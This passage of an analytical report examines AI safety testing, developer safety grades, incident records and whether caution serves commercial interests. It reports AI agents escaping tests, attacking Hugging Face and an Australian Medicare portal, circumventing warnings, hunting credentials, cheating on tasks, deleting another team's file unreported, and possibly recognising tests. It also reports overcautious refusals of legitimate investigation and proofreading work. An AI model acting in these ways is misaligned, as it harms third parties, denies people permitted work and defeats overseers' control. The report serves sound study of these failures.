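- The trap test involved only two planted systems, in a single kind of hacking contest, so it is limited evidence about other tasks.
- Both models reasoned much more about how testers would judge them in the trap test than in the simulation of OpenAI employees' coding tasks. Astra mostly wondered whether the task was impossible on purpose. A model that suspects this may behave better than it would when it believes a task is genuine.
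- OpenAI compared Astra with Sol, while a different model drove most of the attack. Sol's 56% therefore does not tell us how often that model would have fallen for the trap.
- Other tests still found faults. When Astra met a warning or a locked door in simulated office work, it looked for a way around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. In simulated coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra less often than Sol overall, but more often for searching for login credentials, which had helped the agents reach Hugging Face.

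The most serious objection is that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 simulated runs. Those runs resembled the July incident more closely than OpenAI's trap test did, because they offered the model a way onto the internet and many targets, while the trap offered one nearby system. The trap test supports the claim that OpenAI corrected a specific fault, but not that Astra would have stayed in its environment in July.

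### How often tests change decisions

Astra's case is good evidence that a test can change what a company does, because OpenAI announced the new restrictions within a day of reaching its conclusion and linked them to that conclusion. Estimating the benefit of testing, however, requires knowing how often tests change decisions. A handful of such cases cannot establish that rate without a count of the tests that changed nothing, which companies have little reason to write about.

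Selective publication could distort the record greatly. Suppose tests change the decision in 5 of 100 releases, and companies describe all 5 of these in detail but only 10 of the other 95. Tests would then have changed the decision in a third of the published cases (5 of 15), but in only one in 20 of all releases.

Other pressures make failures more visible. When testers find a fault and engineers repair it before release, the public may never hear of it. A break-in at another company is much harder to keep quiet, and Hugging Face had announced this one before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. Published cases may therefore include too many dramatic failures and successes, and too few of the routine tests that make up most of the work.

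To show how often testing changes their decisions, companies could write down before each test what they will do if the result is good, bad or unclear, and publish that plan after the release, whatever the outcome. Outsiders could then compare the plan with what the company did and count the tests whose result would have made no difference.

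## Incidents and misuse compared across developers

If testing and staged release reduce harm, developers that take them more seriously should have fewer harmful incidents than their rivals, other things being equal. Outside groups have graded how cautious developers are, and several public records list incidents. The grades and records partly agree, but developers also differ greatly in other ways that could affect how many incidents they have.

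### Grades for caution

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that studies how AI companies manage risk, graded the safety frameworks of 12 developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Their 65 criteria came from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and covered how a developer identifies, analyses and reduces risks and decides who is responsible. Two researchers divided the scoring, and two others checked the results. Scores ranged from 0% for a criterion that a framework ignored to 100% for an exemplary answer, and a firm promise earned more than a phrase such as "we may consider".

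Anthropic came first with 34% and the Canadian company Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. These scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding standard, but a developer that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54%. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclosed that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

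The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, and each expert decided how to weight the indicators. In the latest edition, from July 2026, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta got a D+. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

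The experts relied mostly on public material and a survey of the companies. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey. Some of their low grades may therefore reflect secrecy more than recklessness.

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both graded five of these companies and ranked them in the same order, except that Meta and Google DeepMind swapped places. This agreement is weaker evidence that the ranking is right because both groups read the same published frameworks.

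### Cheating on the same tasks

The fairest comparison of outcomes comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, because one team gives the same tasks to models from many developers. Its cheating test measures how often agents exploit a loophole instead of doing the job in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and never filed a report.

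These are the results for four developers, using one recent model from each:

| Developer | Framework score, 2025 | Safety Index, July 2026 | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) |
| xAI | 16% | F | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

The more cautious companies' models cheated less, except that Anthropic and OpenAI were in reverse order. But four of the 24 possible orderings of four companies match the grades at least this well, so chance alone would produce such a match one time in six.

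The result also depends on which model represents a company. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, more than Grok 4.7 and nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. A company-wide grade can't explain a gap that wide between two of its models. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for its successor, Opus 5.5.

Faisal puts the margin of error for Opus 5.5 at 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between the leaders mean little. xAI's rate is too far above the leaders' to be due to sampling error.

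Results from other Gray Swan tests are mixed. Single jailbreak attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon, which fits the grades. However, Google's newest models were among the most resistant to prompt injection. A developer can be good at resisting one kind of attack and poor at another, so how well the grades seem to predict results depends on which test is chosen.

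Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. It publishes its data but keeps the test questions secret, so outsiders can check its calculations more easily than its choice of scenarios.

More importantly, the tracker measures behaviour in artificial tasks, not harm. Faisal cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously, so the cheating rate is probably somewhat related to real danger. But the models with the lowest rates may also be the best at recognising a test.

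### Incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

Records of real incidents fit the grades less well. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The best known is the agents' attack on Hugging Face. In early August, Constantin (2026) reported in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that OpenAI had disclosed two more escapes from tests and that one model had broken into a real website.

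In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about it only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Anthropic's known list is shorter. The commentary *anthropic has some alignment problems* mentions three occasions on which a Claude model began attacking outside systems during an evaluation. These three cases are all of one kind, while OpenAI's 19 cover many kinds of misbehaviour, so the counts do not show that OpenAI's agents are six times as dangerous.

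Anthropic's models did worse than OpenAI's when AISI gave them the same cybersecurity challenge. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents from both companies took unauthorised actions online. The Spanish site TIC's en la Web reported in *Los agentes de OpenAI y Anthropic ya mintieron en una prueba* (2026) that there were 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Since the 19 actions happened in only 10 runs, a few bad runs could account for most of the difference.

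xAI has the poor record that its grades would predict. In July 2025, its chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public replies on the social network X. xAI apologised and blamed a code change that had been live for 16 hours. Around New Year 2026, users had Grok turn photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images, and regulators in several countries opened investigations.

These failures don't show that a better safety framework would have helped, because frameworks deal with catastrophic dangers and a company could follow an excellent one while its chatbot insulted people. A more plausible link is that a company careless about one kind of danger is often careless about others. Grok's failures were unusually visible because it replied in public, whereas an agent working inside a company's network may do damage that nobody outside hears about.

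The Future of Life Institute graded all nine companies on safety frameworks and on current harms, and the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.74. But Z.ai and Alibaba, which have published no safety framework, got a C- for current harms, ahead of Meta with a D- and xAI with an F, which both have one.

That correlation probably overstates how well frameworks predict harm. The same seven people gave both sets of grades, and someone impressed by a company's framework may judge its incidents more kindly. The grade for current harms also includes benchmark scores, privacy and the watermarking of AI-generated content, so it only partly measures harms that happened.

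### Reports of misuse

Some developers also publish reports on people they caught misusing their models. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scammers and covert propaganda campaigns. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases.

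Developers' misuse reports show that safeguards and monitoring sometimes stop real misuse, which no laboratory test can show. They are nearly useless for ranking developers, because they leave out the cases a company missed and because a rise in reported cases is ambiguous. A company that reports more cases this year than last may have attracted more criminals, become better at catching them or decided to publish more.

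The reports also can't cover open-weight models properly, because developers can't monitor how people use them. If criminals moved from ChatGPT to a DeepSeek model, OpenAI's figures would improve and DeepSeek's would probably not change.

### Public databases of incidents

Public databases don't rely on the developers, but they have their own biases. The database Reward Hacking in the Wild, introduced under the title *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, contains 3,607 complaints, gathered from public posts, about misbehaving agents. A language model sorted the complaints by type and severity, rating 121 (3.4%) as severe and another 618 (17.1%) as costly to recover from.

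Nobody has verified these complaints. The published ones come from GitHub, where programmers share code, and from two discussion sites popular with technical readers, so the tools that programmers use most will tend to have the most complaints. The AI Incident Database relies heavily on news reports, which focus on famous companies and dramatic failures. Neither source records how often people used each model without trouble.

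### Why honest developers can look worse

The number of incidents the public hears about depends on more than how many happen:

published incidents = uses × harm per use × share detected × share published

A developer whose agents cause more harm can have fewer publicly known incidents if it detects and publishes a smaller share of them. Suppose two developers' agents each carry out a million tasks. The careful developer's agents cause harm once in 10,000 tasks, or 100 times. That developer detects half of these cases and publishes 40% of those, so the public hears of 20. The careless developer's agents cause harm five times as often, or 500 times, but that developer detects only 5% of these cases and publishes 8% of those, so the public hears of two.

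The numbers are invented, but detection does vary. AISI uses a language model to find cheating in its test records and warns that this monitor may miss cases, so its counts are minimums. Its American counterpart, CAISI, likewise describes its cheating figures as what its current tool detects, not as a measure of how any model behaves. A company that barely looks for misbehaviour will find very little, since even specialists can miss it when they look for it.

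Delay also causes errors in these comparisons. A comparison of developers made in August 2026 would have left out the Medicare breach, which had happened two months earlier. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so its July grades could not reflect the Hugging Face attack. One advantage of that timing is that grades assigned before an incident can't have been adjusted to fit it.

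Developers differ in other ways that affect the record:

- **Number of users.** Even if every company's models were equally safe per conversation, OpenAI would probably have more incidents than a company like Cohere, because far more people use ChatGPT.
- **Ability.** A weak model can't break into a government portal. The companies with the highest grades for caution also build some of the most capable models, so they have more opportunities for serious accidents. On a cheating test the bias may run the other way, because a stronger model can more often finish the task honestly.
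- **Money and experience.** Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, asked the Future of Life Institute's chair, Max Tegmark, about the American companies at the top of the index. Tegmark said they might be good at safety because they are American, or because they are the richest and have "been at this the longest", and declined to speculate. A rich company can afford both a long safety framework and better engineers, and the engineers may do most of the good.

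It is sometimes unclear whether a harm should count against a developer. The institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic over a reported link between its models and a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed about 120 children. Krishan reports that Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system. Counting the deaths against Anthropic would affect its safety record more than all its cheating scores do, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether they should be counted.

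### Grading documents instead of conduct

Stelling and colleagues graded frameworks at face value, and they acknowledge that a developer may do more or less than it promises in writing. xAI had promised in its framework to share test results, yet it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. The next month, xAI published a final version of its framework that omitted the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft thresholds for cybersecurity.

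A framework can also meet a criterion and still be useless in practice. For example, a developer gets credit for stating a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model in time. xAI scored 21% for how it analyses risk, the same as Anthropic, but only 5% for what it would do about the risk, compared with Anthropic's 41%. The score for what a developer would do about risk is closer to what should prevent harm, so anyone testing whether frameworks work should probably use it instead of the overall score.

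The grades also go out of date quickly. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute then criticised the new version for weakening a promise to pause. Anyone who compares the 2025 score with the behaviour of models from late 2026 is judging those models by rules Anthropic no longer follows.

### Records that would allow a fair comparison

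The most useful addition would be the number of incidents per million tasks, with every developer using the same definition of an incident. If one company's agents caused one serious incident per million tasks and another's caused two, researchers would need about 23 million tasks from each company to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The largest developers could probably supply that much data quickly. Incident rates would not help with catastrophes, which are too rare to count.

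Developers would also have to search equally hard for incidents and misuse. An independent team could take a random sample of each company's records and search every sample with the same monitor, just as Gray Swan gives every model the same tasks. Otherwise, a company that installed better monitoring would find more incidents and seem to have become more dangerous.

Mandatory reporting would put honest companies at less of a disadvantage, because others could no longer protect their reputations by keeping quiet. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. But the yearly summaries that the state must produce from 2027 will combine the reports and leave out names, so outsiders won't be able to use them to compare companies.

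Even with perfect records, a comparison would cover only a handful of frontier developers, which differ in wealth, users and ability. Following each company over time would partly solve this problem. For example, OpenAI began requiring much wider monitoring of its models in the summer of 2026. If serious incidents per task then fell at OpenAI but not at rivals that had changed nothing, and an outside team had searched every company's records in the same way throughout, the monitoring would be the most likely cause.

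## Whether caution serves commercial interests

No one can yet tell from public records which developers cause the least harm, so many people judge a company's caution by what the company gains from it. Critics suspect that developers use warnings to advertise, restricted access to reward favoured customers, and voluntary tests to avoid regulation.

### Warnings as advertising

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers that the model is powerful. *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay Leicht wrote when OpenAI's o1 was new, argues that alarming test results benefit developers for this reason. Testers are also tempted to emphasize frightening abilities, because these attract attention. How often a model misbehaves is harder to convey, and a headline is almost as effective if the model misbehaves 1% of the time as if it does so 50% of the time.

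In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that the leading American models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, noted that both companies needed new capital before going public. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of human extinction distracts from present dangers such as military AI.

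*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower race while his company was winning it. A slowdown that bound everyone would tend to keep the leader ahead. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggested that a race costing billions may also be a poor sales pitch.

Outside testing by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) showed that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability was real. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that Mythos completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no earlier model had completed it. This is evidence that the warnings about Mythos were not only advertising, which one would expect to exaggerate the danger.

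But Anthropic greatly overestimated its lead. It had estimated that other companies would need 6 to 18 months to release a comparable model. About three weeks after the announcement, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts and had beaten Mythos on a range of shorter tasks. The estimate made Anthropic look further ahead than it was, though it may have been an honest mistake, since Anthropic couldn't see OpenAI's internal work.

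Some people also dismissed the attack on Hugging Face as a stunt to make OpenAI's models sound impressive. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) counted 81 uses of the word "marketing" in one online discussion of the attack. He replied that a stunt would have required Hugging Face to join the deception. His reply is persuasive because Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before OpenAI admitted responsibility.

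Some of the warnings came before the products. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of an investigation by The Information, traces Amodei's fears back to his years at OpenAI. Before OpenAI began training GPT-3, his safety team worried that it might reach human-level intelligence. Their concern delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft by several months, which is hard to explain as salesmanship.

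The same investigation describes a private meeting in early 2026 at which an Anthropic director proposed a cheerful publicity campaign about uses of AI such as drug discovery. Amodei refused, saying that AI raised questions of human survival. During that summer's World Cup, Anthropic ran a television advertisement that opened with bleak images, including a row of gravestones. Amodei's refusal may have been sincere, but the company had evidently found a way to use bleak messages to promote itself.

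Anthropic's warnings may also have hurt the company. On June 22, while US export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models off the market, OpenAI updated its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) described it as a rival to Mythos that met much less publicity and political resistance. Anthropic lost up to 19 days of sales to the controls, but the public evidence doesn't show whether its louder warnings helped bring them about.

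### Who gets the strongest models

Restricted access lets Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from dangerous abilities while keeping them from attackers, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company that gets a model early might build products its competitors can't match, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

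OpenAI runs a similar system. In May it opened a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* reported that the company reserved the least restricted version for authorised defenders of critical infrastructure and worked with large security companies such as Cisco and CrowdStrike.

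National security, as well as favouritism, may have been a reason for keeping others out. The Wall Street Journal reported in the spring that the White House had urged Anthropic, on national security grounds, not to give more organisations access to Mythos. Anthropic nevertheless expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments by early June. About a week later, nine weeks after the warning about the model, it released Fable 5 to everyone. Anthropic would have had little reason to do this if it was protecting an exclusive group of partners, but good reason if it was eager for sales.

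So far, little evidence suggests that the chosen partners gained much over their competitors. In June, Axios reported that Aisle, which sells AI-powered security tools, claimed its system had outperformed Mythos in several tests. Aisle has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, a security company could compete without Anthropic's best model.

Small defenders have a better-supported complaint. Commercial models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the attack on its systems because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Willison adds that Fable 5 refused to proofread his article about the incident and passed the job to a weaker model. He attributes much of this strictness to the US government's threat of export controls.

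Critics also see self-interest in Anthropic's warnings about open-weight models, which compete with its own. The heads of Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta have criticised Amodei directly or indirectly, and 凤凰网 lists exaggerating the dangers of open models among the complaints. But the warnings can benefit Anthropic and still be true. The open-weight GLM-5.3 refused no requests from testers at the security company Irregular, which doesn't sell a rival model.

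### Influence over the rules

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the rules that are supposed to restrain it. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) describes a cynical reading in which AI leaders stress the risks of AI so that regulators will see them as the only people who can manage those risks and turn to them for guidance. She compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which spent decades funding research that cast doubt on the harms of smoking. She accepts that the comparison has limits, because some AI leaders publicise the dangers of their own products.

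Critics disagree about what kind of rules the companies want. Some suspect that fear of AI will produce strict rules that only rich companies can meet. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, has dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Many safety advocates worry instead that developers will ask for rules too weak to constrain them.

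#### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal safety bill that Anthropic had been privately circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

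Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Under the draft, the court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules later. But Hashim preferred Anthropic's draft to the FRONTIER Act on security, on models that escape containment and on AI that automates AI research.

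*Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that the backlash put Anthropic, a company with a reputation for safety, on the defensive. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that lawmakers had wanted to see the company's published ideas in the form of a bill, and that the damage thresholds came from California law. He argued that courts should guard against abuse of a power as great as halting a model, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses it. He promised to revise the language on state laws.

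Cimino also said that the government would keep its export-control powers, which it had used to force Anthropic's models off the market in June. Mowshowitz replied that officials facing a dangerous model need to take it down first and argue afterwards. Hashim read the draft as the work of a company protecting itself from an unpredictable government. That seems right, and it is good evidence that a developer's proposals for regulation reflect its own interests. But the draft doesn't fit the theory that Anthropic wants rules only large companies can meet. It would have let evaluators certify themselves, which would probably have made them cheap to hire, and relief from state laws would have helped Anthropic's rivals too.

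#### Whether voluntary tests delay laws

Leicht fears that voluntary testing gets everyone used to doing nothing about the results. Companies publish alarming findings and release the model anyway. If no disaster follows, opponents of regulation can cite those findings as false alarms the next time evaluators are worried. He wants evaluators to end each evaluation with a clear recommendation, such as not releasing the model or releasing it without limits, and to say whether they are worried about the present model or its successors.

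When Leicht wrote, no jurisdiction required a model to achieve particular test results before release. California and the European Union have since turned some of the companies' voluntary practices into law, so voluntary testing didn't prevent all regulation and may have served as a template for some of it. The United States has no federal law, but Trump has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a hoax that helps China, and his opposition explains the lack of a law at least as well as the companies' testing does.

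Companies are also preparing for a time when laws become easier to pass. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) relays a report, originally from Axios, that executives at several AI companies expect a catastrophic event, most likely a cyberattack, and are briefing members of Congress now to shape the rules that will follow it. OpenAI said that its exercises cover a range of scenarios and treat none as inevitable, while Anthropic declined to comment. These briefings could make emergency rules better informed or more favorable to the companies.

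### Evaluators who need the companies

Outside evaluators usually need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and the developer decides how long they get. Leicht notes that prominent testing organisations also share donors with policy groups that campaign for more testing, which makes both easy to attack. He gives the example of Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft a California safety bill while he was involved with the testing company Gray Swan. Hendrycks later resolved the conflict of interest, but Leicht thinks the bill had already lost support because of it.

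These ties create opposing incentives. Donors and campaigners may welcome frightening results, while a developer about to release a model may prefer reassuring ones. University researchers also have ties to the industry. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, which found that 88% of AI faculty and 97% of those in ethics had at some point worked for or taken money from large technology companies. A single old grant would count, so the figures show contact with these companies but don't establish bias. But research on other industries has found that industry-funded studies tend to reach conclusions that favor the industry.

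Under Anthropic's leaked draft, developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent danger to the government within 72 hours. Neither rule would stop a developer from hiring a more lenient evaluator next time. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

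In the earlier theoretical example, switching from the better test to the weaker one would more than double the chance that a passing model is dangerous, but the public would see a pass in both cases.

Some evaluators report unwelcome findings even though they depend on developers. Apollo Research needed OpenAI's permission to test GPT-6 Astra, yet it refused to treat the model's low rate of misbehaviour as reassuring. AISI, a government body, found Astra going after outside targets. Developers therefore don't always get the results they want, but these cases can't show how many evaluators softened a finding or never got access.

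### Amodei's nine costly decisions

Amodei answered the charge of self-interest directly. On October 21, 2026, replying to criticism from Calvin, he listed nine decisions from the previous year that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises the list. The commercial benefits in this table are possible explanations, not established ones:

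| Decision | What outsiders can confirm | Possible commercial benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Holding Mythos back | The restrictions from April to June, but not that the model existed in February | Publicity, or time to find enough computers to serve it |
| Strict biological safeguards | Refusals of legitimate work, but not lost sales | Avoiding a scandal |
| Detailed reports and system cards | The documents | Displaying the models' abilities |
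| Backing California's safety law, SB 53 | Public support, but not private lobbying | A law close to Anthropic's existing practice |
| Publishing a policy essay | The text | Influence over future rules |
| A dispute with the US Department of War | The dispute, and reported complaints from investors | A better reputation with some customers and staff |
| Supporting export controls | The public position | Slower Chinese competitors |
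| Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | The stated policy, but not lost revenue | Keeping its models from competitors |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | The transfer, once it appears in financial filings | Goodwill before a stock-market listing |

Only the first three decisions concern testing or release, and holding Mythos back was probably the most expensive of them. Amodei said it had likely lost Anthropic a significant part of a lead of several months. If Anthropic had the model in February, releasing it immediately would have put the company two to three months ahead of AISI's results for GPT-5.5. That lead had gone by the time Fable 5 came out in June. The public dates therefore support Amodei's claim, if the February date is right. But companies rarely sell a model on the day they finish training it, so ordinary preparation would have accounted for some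 of the delay.

It is harder to check whether the biological safeguards lose Anthropic customers. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's claims that biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's filters are and that rivals mention this strictness in their sales pitches. Rivals' sales material could confirm the second claim. Amodei also said that Anthropic had blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. If so, the safeguards may have prevented harm as well as lost customers.

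People can easily count the policy essay on either side. Amodei listed it as a sacrifice, but according to Cimino, the draft bill translated the essay's proposals into legal language, and Calvin listed that bill among Anthropic's failures.

Calvin's list also had nine items. Four concerned Anthropic's drive to build stronger AI, including $500 billion in deals for computing power and a team designing its own chips. Amodei called these ordinary business that predated his call for a slower race. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled others better, including a letter to Congress in which it attributed Claude's attacks on outside systems to a misconfigured test rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from that letter. Neither man chose his examples at random, so the lengths of the lists prove little. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's nine decisions were costly but thinks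 other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

Amodei's strategy is hard to disprove. He calls it a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that a company can build AI responsibly and so raises the standard for everyone. He says this works much better if Anthropic is at the frontier. On that view, chips, computing deals and profits all serve safety, so almost any successful business decision fits the strategy. Refusing something profitable is therefore much better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than investing in something profitable.

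OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told ABC News that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI withheld Astra's strongest cyber functions from most users, but not what the pause cost or how long it delayed the release.

### Commitments that loosened

Companies' behaviour when caution becomes expensive is more revealing. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its safety framework with a third version. Calvin objected that the new version dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. He also objected that a separate "frontier compliance framework" contained nothing binding about models that Anthropic uses only internally. Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility.

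The defence has some merit. In Li Gan's race model, one company's restraint reduces risk only about a quarter as much as a rule binding everyone. A company that keeps a promise to stop may lose its influence and achieve little. But if a company can drop the promise when it becomes hard to keep, outsiders can't rely on it when it matters.

Anthropic weakened its written commitment in the same month that it says it first had Mythos-class models, but it later held Mythos back. This suggests that a weaker promise doesn't always lead to less caution. It also means that Anthropic's later restraint depended more on its leaders' judgement than on a rule.

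OpenAI's 2025 clause on rivals has a similar weakness, because it lets the company lower its safeguards just when strict ones are most likely to lose it customers. The clause's rationale is that a safeguard does little good if people can easily get the same help elsewhere.

An early test of the clause came in late August 2026, when the Chinese developer Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights with weak safeguards. OpenAI still withheld Astra's strongest cyber functions from most users when it released the model about six days later. But Astra was much more capable than GLM-5.3, so OpenAI would have struggled to justify an exception. A rival model as capable as Astra, released without such limits, would be a more revealing test.

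Time for testing is also easy to cut. Apollo had only three days with Astra, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* described companies cutting short planned tests when a rival made a breakthrough. The short testing period doesn't prove that OpenAI was hurrying for commercial reasons, because Apollo's staff and schedule may also have limited the work. A public record of how much time each evaluator asked for and received would help settle this.

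#### People inside the companies

Some employees have concluded that their companies are not careful enough. In September 2026, the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon resigned in a public post that called for a pause in development to keep superhuman systems from escaping their makers' control. ABC News reported that the companies saw his post as an opportunity to highlight their safety work. Anthropic's spokesperson told ABC that the company had called for regulation for several years.

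Coxon gave up a salary and some influence by resigning, so he was probably sincere. His resignation is weaker evidence about Anthropic's motives, because a company can care about safety and still do less than one of its engineers thinks necessary.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a November report by Axios, based on more than two dozen sources, that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic now consider their companies' strongest unreleased models too dangerous to make public. People inside both companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use and even whether to train new ones. Staff would have little reason to argue about the danger in private if executives had invented it to impress customers. A company that kept a model internal would lose sales, but it could still benefit by using the model to speed up its research.

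### Evidence that would separate the motives

A company's motive doesn't determine whether its caution works. A filter that blocks a would-be poisoner works equally well if the developer installed it to avoid a lawsuit. To learn about motive, one has to ask how much more likely an action would be if the company cared about safety than if it cared only about money:

new odds of concern = old odds × (chance of the action with concern / chance of it without)

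Suppose, for illustration, that a company with real concern about safety would publish a warning 90% of the time and a purely commercial company would do so 60% of the time. If the two kinds of company are equally likely at first, a warning raises the probability of real concern from 50% to only 60%. If a concerned company would give up a valuable lead 50% of the time and a purely commercial company 10% of the time, giving up the lead raises that probability from 50% to 83%. Real companies have mixed motives, and their founders, employees and investors may want different things, so the calculation is only a guide to which evidence is worth collecting.

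Several kinds of evidence would be more informative than further statements of concern:

- **Spare capacity during a delay.** If Anthropic's records from early 2026 showed that it had enough computers to sell Mythos widely, a shortage could not explain the wait. If it lacked them, the delay cost it much less than Amodei suggests.
- **Decisions about access.** Developers could publish their criteria for restricted models and the kinds of organisation they turned away. If big customers got in ahead of hospitals or water companies with equally good security staff, money would be the likelier explanation.
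- **Unflattering results.** Reports of dangerous abilities can attract customers, but reports that a model lies or ignores its limits probably don't. Anthropic's decision to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models is modest evidence of candour, because it had little to gain from doing so.
- **Support for rules that would hurt.** Anthropic has promised to revise its draft bill. A version that required licensed evaluators and let the government stop a dangerous model quickly would expose the company to another shutdown like the one in June. Continued support for such a bill once it had a real chance of passing would be strong evidence that Anthropic puts safety ahead of its own convenience.

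## Outside checks on safety claims

Outsiders can check a company's safety claim without knowing its motives if the claim specifies a test, a threshold and a result that others can reproduce or refute. They can rerun the test to check a reported failure rate, but they can't check a general statement such as "our model is safe" this way. A company that expects others to check its results has less to gain from exaggerating them.

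These benefits depend on someone having the access and the time to run the check, both of which the company under examination usually controls.

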